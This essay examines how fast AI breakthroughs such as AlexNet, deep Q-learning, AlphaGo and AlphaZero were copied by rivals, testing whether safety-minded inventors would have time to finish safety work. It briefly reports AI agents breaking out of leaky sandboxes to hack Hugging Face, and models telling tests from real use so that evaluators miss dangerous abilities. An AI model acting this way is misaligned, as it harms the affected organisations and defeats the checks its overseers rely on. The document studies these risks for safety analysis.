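# How fast AI breakthroughs spread, and how much time a safety-minded inventor would have

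## What lead time means and why it matters for safety

In artificial intelligence (AI), lead time is the time between an inventor first getting a new technique to work and a rival first putting something comparable to use. Businesses watch it because it is how long they can sell what nobody else has. It also matters for safety. Some researchers believe that today's AI systems will never become dangerous, independently acting machines, that such machines would require a new invention, and that the inventors will be able to make it safe. Even if all of that is true, the inventors' care helps little if a less careful competitor copies the idea and switches on an unsafe version while they are still testing theirs. Lead time therefore limits how much safety work the inventors can finish, and AI has produced enough inventions since 2012 to estimate it from past cases.

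### What a rival has to copy

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or half a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It is made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a factor, adds the products and passes a result to the next layer. These factors are called *weights*, and large networks have billions of them. Anyone with the weights file and the code to run it has the finished system.

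*Training* sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin by learning to predict the next word in huge quantities of text. Developers then refine them for particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to what developers do after that initial stage.

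A network's *architecture* is what its parts compute and how they connect. Developers settle it before training starts. A few pages of a research paper can often describe an architecture well enough for a competent outsider to build it, though the copy will have random weights and none of the abilities that come from training.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward, without example answers to imitate. The system tries something, gets a score, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score tends to come late. A chess program gets its score only when the game is over, so the method has to work backwards and give each move its share of the credit or blame, as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains. With language models, people rate the outputs, or a computer checks them if they are programs or mathematical proofs.

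A *paradigm* is the combination of architecture, training method and data that other work builds on. A rival who only reads about a new paradigm must still find the data, pay for the computing and work out whatever the paper left out. Getting the weights lets a rival skip nearly all of this, and some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models.

### The argument under test

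Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the view that the inventors will take care of safety. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, served as Meta's chief AI scientist, and then founded AMI Labs to build the successor to LLMs. He most recently made this case at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, which the Korean reporter 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (roughly, "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"). LeCun said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He said robots that can do things nobody trained them for will need a completely new kind of system, one that predicts what comes next as a person does. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

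The technical reasoning behind this is better than the slogan about science fiction. LeCun says LLMs need training for every sort of situation they may meet, and because the possible questions are endless, there is always one that makes a seemingly clever system talk nonsense. He wants a *world model* instead, a network that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can plan by searching for a series of actions whose predicted result is what its user asked for.

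Safety then enters as a condition on the search. AMI Labs, in *Real World. Real Intelligence*, describes systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". Written out, the planner solves something like

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} C(s_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\;\; g(s_t)\le 0 \text{ for every } t$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the world at that step, $f$ the world model, $C$ the distance between the final state and the goal, and $g$ a measure that turns positive when a state is forbidden. The machine throws out any plan whose predicted course breaks the rule, including plans of a type it has never met before. In a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called this safety "by design", as opposed to the fine-tuning that developers use on LLMs. If his complaint about endless questions is right, fine-tuning will always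 leave gaps, and a rule inside the planner looks like a real improvement.

The strongest version of the argument is that LLMs will not become dangerous general agents, that any AI that does will need a new paradigm, that this paradigm has a natural place to put safety rules, and that its inventors know this and intend to use it.

Many people reject the first step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were present-day systems, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his answer implies that existing agents can do real damage when poorly supervised, and a careless rival would probably supervise them poorly. His answer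 therefore counts against the first step only in the extreme case of machines taking control.

Lead time matters to LeCun's opponents in this dispute too. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, wants companies to stop building ever more capable systems, yet his nonprofit LawZero is trying to develop AI "designed to be trustworthy and safe", as CBS News reports in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He too would have to finish before someone else built AI badly.

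### The missing premise

Getting from "the inventors can make it safe" to "it will be safe" requires the assumption that the safe version will be ready before someone else deploys an unsafe one, or some substitute for that assumption. LeCun did not state it in his Seoul remarks.

Lead time would matter less if rivals copied the safety along with the capability. If the guardrails were inseparable from the planner, anyone who copied it would get them too, wanted or not, and this is the main appeal of building safety into the design. The formula above gives little support for that hope, because removing the condition on $g$ leaves a working planner with more plans to choose from. The guardrails protect people only to the extent that $f$ predicts correctly and $g$ captures what people would count as harm. Getting both right and checking them is the slow part, so a rival in a hurry could save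 time by skipping it.

Regulation could also keep AI safe. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises LeCun as expecting AI to become as safe as aircraft through careful engineering and regulation. The regulation matters a great deal, because no manufacturer may sell an airliner that fails certification, so passengers don't depend on the best manufacturer staying ahead of the worst. If every developer of the new paradigm had to meet an enforced standard like that from the start, the inventors' lead would hardly matter, but without one, safety has to depend on that lead.

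In another reply, also from Seoul, LeCun says that AI advances gradually in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear. Gradual progress would help a good deal, because the first careless copies would be weak and people could learn from their failures. But even if the early systems are weak, we still wouldn't know who will run the later, stronger ones. LeCun's own recollections also suggest that copying is fast. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, basically every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network.

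### Five dates, and four things called a lead

People quote very different figures for how far ahead some laboratory is, often because they start and stop the clock at different events. Five dates sort most of this out:

- *Internal result*: the inventor first has the thing working, whether or not anyone outside knows.
- *Disclosure*: the public learns of it, through a paper, a demonstration or a product.
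- *First match*: a rival equals the inventor's result on the same test or task.
- *First rival deployment*: a rival puts something comparable to use.
- *Wide availability*: anyone with modest means can run or rebuild the system.

Heron, an invented company, gets a new kind of planner working in January 2031 and publishes in July. A competitor matches its test results in November and releases a product in March 2032. In January 2033, someone releases open weights that run on a cheap rented machine. How long was Heron's lead?

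| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | First match | 4 months | How long Heron stood alone on the public scoreboard |
| Disclosure | First rival deployment | 8 months | How long a rival took to field a version once the news was out |
| Internal result | First rival deployment | 14 months | Lead time |
| Internal result | Wide availability | 24 months | How long before almost anyone could have it |

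All four answers are correct, and the longest is six times the shortest. The 14-month answer is the relevant one for the argument under test, because the inventors can start their safety work once they have a working system, and the danger from others starts when a rival uses one. Outsiders often know when a result was disclosed but can only guess when it was achieved internally, so a figure measured from disclosure is a minimum for the lead time.

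Heron's 14-month lead consists of six months of silence and eight months in which the competitor, knowing the invention was possible, built its own. If Heron had published in January and the competitor had still needed eight months, the lead would have been eight months. AMI Labs says it will work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". LeCun has serious reasons for openness. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he fears for culture and democracy if a handful of companies build everyone's assistants. In November 2026 he called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings about open models "medieval obscurantism", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). But an inventor who publishes promptly gives up the silent months, and one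 who also releases the weights gives up most of the rest. It is hard to believe both that the inventors' care will protect us and that they should give the invention to everyone at once, unless one also believes that careless people can do little harm with it.

The dates may not come in the order listed. A rival working on the same idea may reach it before the inventor publishes anything, in which case staying silent gains the inventor no time. If the first rival to deploy does so by releasing open weights, deployment and wide availability can fall on the same day.

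The time between a rival matching a result and deploying it also varies a lot. Matching a test score takes only one good run, and the system may be too slow and expensive for everyday use or tuned to that test. A product has to work cheaply and reliably for the public, which takes chips and engineers. So a match usually makes the rival look closer to deployment than it is. But systems can do harm before anyone sells them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be in sandboxes. A cautious inventor would therefore assume that harm could begin as soon as a rival first matches its result, and would expect it by the first deployment.

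### Lag and catch-up time

People often confuse lag with catch-up time. *Lag* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

Suppose the leader scores 80 on a test and the follower scores 60, a score the leader passed ten months ago. The lag is ten months. The leader then stops to work on safety. The follower will catch up in four months if it gains five points a month, or in twenty months if it gains one. The lag is the same in both cases because it depends on how fast the leader improved in the past, while the time to catch up depends on how fast the follower improves from now on.

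Followers can be faster than the leader was, since they know the goal is reachable and can skip the leader's dead ends. They can also be slower, because they lack chips or skilled people. An inventor who is ten months ahead may therefore be able to pause for more or less than ten months before others catch up. This catch-up time matters more for planning a pause than the current lead does, but it is harder to measure because leaders seldom stop.

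### The first careless rival

Suppose nine of Heron's competitors would each need 24 months to deploy their own planner and the tenth needs 14. The average is 23 months, but Heron may have only 14. If one bad deployment can do irreversible damage, Heron's lead time ends when the first careless competitor is able to deploy, however responsible the others are. The risk grows with the number of competitors. If each of ten has an independent one-in-ten chance of deploying an unsafe version within a year, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. With three competitors it is 27%. Real competitors read the same papers and hire from the same teams, so their chances are not independent, and the true figure for ten would probably be lower than 65%. It would still be well above one in ten unless they all moved practically in step. Careless competitors also tend to be faster,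 because skipping the testing lets them ship sooner.

All this assumes that the harm is large and hard to reverse. If a careless deployment causes only local damage, the average rival matters more than the first one, and an early accident might make other rivals more careful.

Safety work uses the same lead time as development. Suppose Heron needs nine months to turn its laboratory result into a usable system, without any safety work. That leaves five months of its 14-month lead. If making the planner safe takes eight months and can't begin until the usable system exists, the safe version arrives in month 17, three months after the competitor's. Heron would then have to choose, with its investors weighing in, between releasing late and releasing before the safety work is finished.

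Some of the work can be done alongside the engineering, and some can be done before the invention without using any lead time. LeCun seems to think there is time for this early work. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Final testing is harder to do early because it needs the system itself. It is also getting harder to do well. Bengio and his co-writers report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

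Whether a delay shortens Heron's lead depends on how its rivals are getting their knowledge. If they can only imitate, and nothing leaks, Heron can spend extra months on safety without losing any of its lead, because the rivals' eight months won't start until it publishes. If they are already working on the same idea, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. Heron usually won't know which situation it is in.

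## Deep convolutional networks after AlexNet, 2012 to 2015

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. In October 2012 it won ImageNet, a yearly image recognition competition, by a wide margin, and a year later most entrants were using its method. The dates are unusually easy to check because the organisers set everyone the same test and published every team's score. The inventors published their method and code almost at once, so the case gives a rough idea of how long rivals need to copy a breakthrough when nothing is kept secret.

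### What AlexNet added to an old design

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In an ordinary layer, every unit has its own weight for every one of those numbers. A convolutional layer uses small filters instead. AlexNet's first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, and the network slides each one across the picture four pixels at a time, computing at each position

$$y_{i,j}=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{u=1}^{11}\sum_{v=1}^{11}\sum_{c=1}^{3} w_{u,v,c}\,x_{4i+u,\,4j+v,\,c}\Big)$$

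where $x$ is the picture, $w$ the filter's weights, $b$ a constant, and $c$ runs over the three colours. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that picks out a vertical edge does so anywhere in the picture. This saves an enormous number of weights. The first layer's 96 filters have about 35,000 between them, while an ordinary layer with as many inputs and outputs would need some 38 billion. Later layers run their own filters over the results and combine simple patterns into larger ones.

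Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, and by 1990 LeCun was using them to read handwritten digits. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attributed the long wait that followed to the computing power needed to train large ones on detailed photographs. Their network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights.

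Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw video games, made training AlexNet practical because they do many multiplications at once. Krizhevsky wrote fast convolution code for them and split the network across two gaming cards. The cards went through 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times in five to six days.

Older networks passed each unit's sum through a curve such as $\tanh(x)$, which flattens out when $x$ is large. On the flat part, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so training is slow. AlexNet instead used *rectified linear units*, which compute $\max(0,x)$ and keep the same slope however large $x$ gets. On a small test network, the change let training reach a given error in about a sixth as many steps.

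A network with 60 million weights can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training pictures and then does badly on new ones. To prevent this, the team cropped and mirrored the pictures to make many versions of each. They also used *dropout*, which randomly switches off half the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

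### The 2012 result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, labelled with help from paid online workers. The competition used a subset with 1,000 categories. Under the rules in ImageNet (2012), a program may name five categories for each test photograph. *Top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among the five. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph often shows several things but has only one label.

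The Toronto team's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The best entry of 2011 had an error of 25.8% on a slightly different set of categories, so the older methods seem to have stalled. In those methods, engineers chose which features of a picture to measure, such as edges and colour statistics, and training determined only the later steps. Judging by the results and method notes in ImageNet (2012), all five of the other classification teams worked this way.

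AlexNet's 15.3% error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also learned from extra ImageNet photographs. An average of five networks trained only on the competition's data had an error rate of 16.4%, which is a slightly fairer baseline for comparison with later years.

### Thirteen months to a match

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who organised the competition, call 2012 a turning point. The 2013 round drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and they report that the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks. The method notes in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) are detailed enough to count exactly how many classification entries did.

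| Year | Classification teams using deep convolutional networks | Winner | Winning top-5 error, competition data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 of 6 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 16 of 18 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Almost all | Google | 6.7% |

The organisers kept the classification data unchanged from 2012, so the errors are comparable. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Microsoft's ResNet reduced the error to 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained human. A different organisation won each year from 2012 to 2015. Google employed AlexNet's three inventors by 2014, but none of them was on its winning team that year.

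Nine teams in the 2013 ImageNet competition beat AlexNet's 2012 error rate of 16.4%, although the ninth, from Microsoft, did so by less than the margin of error. Oxford and Amsterdam had both entered hand-designed systems in 2012. After they switched to convolutional networks, Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0% to 15.2% and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. The Tokyo group stayed with hand-designed features and had an error rate of 24.4%. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, achieved 13.6%.

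Matthew Zeiler of New York University was the first to publish results that matched Krizhevsky's. On 12 November 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler, 2013) reported designs that outperformed Krizhevsky's on ImageNet. Two days later, ImageNet (2013) announced that Zeiler had won the competition with his company, Clarifai. This was thirteen months after the Toronto team presented its network.

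The inventors did not enter the 2013 classification task, so the thirteen months measure how long rivals took to match the 2012 result, not how far behind Hinton's group they were by then. The figure is probably too long, because the competition was annual and a team that had caught up by April might not have shown it until November.

### Released code

Krizhevsky put his GPU software, *cuda-convnet*, on the web, and his paper links to it. The team from Singapore that came second in 2013 thanked him for sharing the core code, and a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security built its entry on cuda-convnet.

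At Berkeley, Yangqing Jia, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell rebuilt AlexNet as open-source software called *Decaf*. They entered the competition to promote a version that anyone could easily use. Their single network had an error of 19.2%, about a percentage point higher than a single Toronto network, and they attributed the difference to one trick they had left out. They put up an online demonstration and promised to release the trained weights. A team at the electronics company NEC was already using a publicly available trained network as one component of its entry.

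Jia's next package, *Caffe*, spread further. Russakovsky and colleagues report that Oxford built its 2014 entry on Caffe and came second in classification, and that teams in Korea, the Czech Republic and China also cited it.

Even with the code available, seven of the sixteen teams that used convolutional networks in 2013 failed to match AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. The Chinese ministry's institute trained a smaller network on one graphics card for two days and got 26.2%, no better than the best hand-designed system of the year before. Another group, from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities, had written software that it described as 30 to 40% faster than cuda-convnet, but it reached only 21.7%. Some of these teams were testing software or saving computing time rather than trying to win. Even so, a group with the paper and working code had only slightly better than even odds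 of matching AlexNet after a year.

### Google's photo search and the new laboratories

Google moved much faster than the competition results suggest. In *Improving Photo Search*, Rosenberg (2013) says that after the October result, his team at Google trained networks similar to the Toronto ones, using software the company already had for large neural networks. On Google's own test photographs, these networks had twice the average precision of the other approaches the team had tried. By his account, Google acquired the rights to the technology only after this test.

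The inventors incorporated a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced its sale to Google on 12 March 2013. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, and Hinton split his time between Google and the university. Google did not disclose the price, according to AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013).

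If Rosenberg's order of events is right, Google had a working copy within about five months, before it bought the inventors' company. The copy doesn't count as a strict match, because Google tested it on different photographs. The purchase still gave Google the rights and the people, and it gave the inventors computing power. Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review that Google had asked Hinton if he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

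On 23 May 2013 Google (2013) announced that, starting that day, people could use computer vision to search their own photographs without labelling them first. Rosenberg writes that Google took the research from an academic laboratory to launch "in just a little over six months". It was a little over seven from the workshop in October, so he may be counting from when Google began work. In that time his team chose some 2,000 categories and gathered about 5,000 training pictures for each. It then dropped the categories that the network recognised least precisely, which left 1,100. This was a sensible precaution, and the team could stop there because the remaining mistakes, such as taking a goat for a dog, did little harm.

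Other companies also hired specialists. In December 2013 Facebook announced that LeCun would head its research centre (Braun, 2014). LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, had just competed in ImageNet with a New York University team and was himself among those catching up with AlexNet. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's neural network group, went on to lead research at the Chinese search company Baidu, according to The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*.

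Google and Microsoft already used deep learning for speech, and a press report that Microsoft (2014) quoted in a talk describes Facebook as following them into deep learning. Google could copy AlexNet within months partly because it already had the software and staff.

### The five dates

Google's photo search is hard to count as a rival's product because Google had bought the inventors' company. The earliest clear example of a rival's product is Impala, a phone app from Euvision, which entered the competition jointly with the University of Amsterdam. The team's notes for the competition workshop of 7 December 2013 describe the app as already available. A version of their system running on an iPhone 5s had an error of 16.6%, matching AlexNet's score within the margin of error. Nobody in the competition had got below 22% without a convolutional network, so the app almost certainly used one.

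| Date | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal result | By 30 September 2012 | Deadline for competition entries |
| Disclosure | 12 October 2012 | Talk at the competition workshop in Florence |
| First match | 12 November 2013 | Zeiler's paper |
| First rival deployment | By 7 December 2013 | Euvision's phone app |
| Wide availability | By 7 December 2013 | Berkeley's Decaf, with open code and an online demonstration |

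The lead time was about fourteen months. It may have been longer, since AlexNet was presumably working some time before the deadline, or shorter, since another company could have used a copy before Euvision without announcing it. Wide availability arguably came earlier too, because from the end of 2012 a skilled programmer with two gaming cards could have used Krizhevsky's own code.

The lead would be less than eight months if Google were counted as a rival. That figure may be more useful to a safety-minded inventor, because inventors who sell their company usually give up the final say over when a product is ready. Google launched its photo search ten weeks after the university announced the sale.

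### What spread

The field already knew the ideas behind AlexNet. Krizhevsky and his co-authors cite earlier work for nearly every ingredient. Vinod Nair and Hinton had published on rectified units in 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues had trained convolutional networks on GPUs by 2011, and Hinton's group had posted its paper on dropout in July 2012. Nobody had yet shown that these methods, combined on a large enough scale, would beat hand-designed features on a hard public test. In 2012 one classification team in six used this approach, and a year later nearly all did.

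The proof and the code came out within about two months of each other, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more. The proof seems to have been enough for groups already well equipped. Google rebuilt the network on its own software, and Zeiler used GPU methods he had published in 2011. Released code probably mattered more to groups without such tools, although mixed results with it in 2013 suggest they also needed practice.

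A new paradigm built from published parts would probably spread in the same way. Its inventors could keep their code private, but once they showed that it worked, rivals with the right staff and computers would know what to build. AlexNet's inventors had also published a full description, so it is unclear how much longer Google would have needed with only the winning score.

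## Deep reinforcement learning for games, 2013 to 2019

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network with many layers by trial and reward. Its best-known early successes came from DeepMind, a London company that later became part of Google. DeepMind trained networks to play Atari video games in 2013, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and built a program that taught itself chess in 2017. Unlike AlexNet's inventors, who published their code along with their method, DeepMind published its methods but kept the code and weights of its Go programs private. Rivals had to rebuild the programs from the papers, which took between a few months and about two years.

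### Deep Q-learning

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a network that learned seven games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, from the picture on the screen. The network receives the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each joystick action. That number, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates how many points the player will go on to score if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. With good estimates, playing is easy, because the program just takes the action with the highest number. To get good estimates, training repeats four steps:

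1. The program picks the action with the highest $Q$, or sometimes a random one, so that it discovers moves it would otherwise never try.
2. An emulator, which is software that imitates the console, carries out the action and returns the next screen $s'$ and the reward $r$, which is the change in the score.
3. The program stores what happened in a memory of the last million steps.
4. It draws 32 stored steps at random and uses them to adjust the weights.

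For a single stored step, the adjustment to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta)-Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes distant points count for less. Suppose the network expected 5 points from moving left. The move earns 1 point, and the network's best estimate from the new screen is 6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the better-informed estimate is $1+0.9\times 6=6.4$, so the update pushes the 5 towards 6.4. After many such updates, a reward raises the estimates for the moves that led up to it, even if they came long before.

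The random draws matter because consecutive screens are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order can get stuck on a poor strategy. Researchers had both Q-learning and the replay memory by 1993, but they mostly avoided combining Q-learning with large networks because training could become unstable. DeepMind also used Krizhevsky's open GPU code from AlexNet for its convolutions, and cropped the screen to a square because that code required square images.

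The network averaged 168 points at Breakout, compared with 31 for a human expert, and also beat the expert at Pong and Enduro. At Seaquest, a submarine game that rewards longer-term planning, it scored 1,705, while the expert scored 28,010.

Outside researchers were extending the method by July 2016, when *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) applied it to two of the hardest Atari games. The programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a tutorial version that beat Pong with a single hidden layer of 200 units, according to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021). Covering the whole range of Atari games took much longer. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a set of 57 games to 2020.

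### Tree search and self-play

Go offers about 250 possible moves per turn, too many for a program to look far ahead by trying them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human experts' games and then improved by playing itself, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it published the method in *Nature*. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, used no human games and was stronger.

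AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. Given a position, it outputs a probability $P$ for each possible move, meaning how likely that move is to be the best, and a value $v$, which estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest

$$V+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

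where $V$ is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond that move, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is how often it has tried all the moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network likes but the search has hardly tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result changes the averages for the moves that led there. After hundreds of these simulations, the program plays a move that the search visited often.

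The program plays whole games against itself this way and then trains on them by reducing

$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the actual result of the game, $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's list of move probabilities, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The search usually chooses better than the network's first guess because it has looked ahead. Training makes the network's first guess more like the search's choice, and the next search then starts from better guesses. Play starts out random, and this cycle can take it past the best humans.

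*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied AlphaZero, a slightly simpler version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Playing the training games took 5,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. Computers had been better than humans at chess for twenty years, but AlphaZero was new in reaching that level from the rules alone.

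### How rivals rebuilt the Go programs

The Chinese company Tencent began work on its own Go program, Fine Art, in early 2016. By the end of the year, it played as well as human professionals. By March 2017, a year after AlphaGo's match with Lee, Fine Art had won a major computer Go tournament that AlphaGo did not enter. It had also beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, several times on a public Go server.

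AlphaGo Zero's method spread even faster. About a week after the paper came out, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the code for Leela Zero, a near-exact reconstruction. He had no data centre, so he asked volunteers to run the self-play games. Their computers downloaded the latest network, played games against themselves and sent the games to a central server, which used them to train the next network. More than 500 machines were usually connected. Self-play suits this arrangement because each game is independent, so the machines don't need to communicate with each other while they play.

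Facebook had the hardware to go faster. Tian and Zitnick (2018) say in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that their team started its reconstruction early in 2018. On 2 May it released the code and a trained model that had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The team first claimed a 200–0 record against Leela Zero, but a day later it found that it had given its opponent too little thinking time, and the corrected record was 198–2. The work therefore took at most four months, and the release came six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

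The win over the professionals, which reached 20–0 with more games, is good evidence of superhuman play, but nobody could test ELF OpenGo against AlphaGo Zero. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, call their program "arguably comparable" to the smaller AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained for three days, rather than the larger one, which it trained for forty. The Facebook team had to guess several settings that DeepMind's papers left out, including the constant $c$ in the search formula. It also changed its code partway through training the first model, so it couldn't reproduce that model and later trained another from scratch.

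David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in February 2019. A later version of his paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), reports a training run that beat ELF OpenGo's final model with about a fiftieth of the computation. Among other changes, KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game, which helps it learn where it went wrong as well as whether it lost.

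The developers report the training figures below. Wu measured the strength of Leela Zero and KataGo against ELF OpenGo.

| Program | Computing for self-play | Training time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | November 2017 to February 2021 | Late versions well above ELF OpenGo |
| ELF OpenGo, final model | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days | Above the version that beat professionals 20–0 |
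| KataGo, 19-day run | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | Won 60 to 64% of games against ELF OpenGo |

Leela Zero trained partly on games that ELF OpenGo's networks had generated, so one team's released weights sped up another team's copy. All three teams also had experience writing game programs. Pascutto had been writing Go programs for about a decade, Yuandong Tian had built an earlier Go program at Facebook, and Wu had written a champion program for another board game. DeepMind's secrecy about its code seems to have delayed teams this experienced by months rather than years.

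Finding out what was wrong with such programs took longer than copying them. Tian and colleagues noticed that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, long forced sequences that human beginners learn to read. But five years passed after AlphaGo Zero before *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (November 2022) described opponents trained to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Someone might have found the weakness sooner by looking harder, but the delay is still a bad sign for an inventor who hopes to find every serious flaw before rivals catch up.

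### Volunteers rebuild the chess program

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, about a month after the AlphaZero paper. The program adapted Leela Zero's code and used the same volunteer system. In April it entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship, one of the main computer chess competitions, and lost 25 of its 28 games. Its only win came when the opposing program crashed. By September it could compete with the strongest chess programs.

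In December 2018 DeepMind published a fuller account of AlphaZero, with design and training details that it had previously left out. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero soon adopted them, which made their program stronger and its training more efficient. In February 2019 the program won its first major title, the championship's cup competition, without losing a game. This was fourteen months after the first AlphaZero paper. In May it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 over 100 games.

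AlphaZero had passed Stockfish after four hours of training, so the volunteers' lack of hardware slowed them down a lot. It didn't stop them, though, and they released every network for free as they trained it.

### The five dates for Atari, Go and chess

| Date | Atari play | Superhuman Go | Superhuman chess from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal result | By 19 December 2013 | October 2015, win over Fan Hui | By December 2017 |
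| Disclosure | 19 December 2013 | 27 January 2016 | December 2017 |
| First match | Unclear, probably before July 2016 | By March 2017, Fine Art | By May 2019, Leela Chess Zero |
| First rival deployment | No clear case | By March 2017, Fine Art on a public server | By May 2019, Leela Chess Zero |
| Wide availability | Probably by July 2016 | 2 May 2018, ELF OpenGo | By May 2019, Leela Chess Zero |

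DeepMind's lead in Go was about seventeen months, counting from AlphaGo's match against Fan. But Fan was much weaker than the world's best players, so AlphaGo may not have been superhuman until shortly before it played Lee, and counting from that match gives twelve months. In chess the lead was also about seventeen months, if matching AlphaZero means beating Stockfish over 100 games as it did. That figure is probably too long, because Stockfish had improved in the meantime. The last three chess dates coincide because anyone could download Leela Chess Zero's networks as soon as the volunteers had trained them.

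### Why the method produced few products

By 2019 anyone could download superhuman Go and chess programs, together with the code that trained them. Players used them to study, and Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) reports that researchers widely used ELF OpenGo as a benchmark. But the method didn't lead to many products outside games, because it needs two things that most jobs lack.

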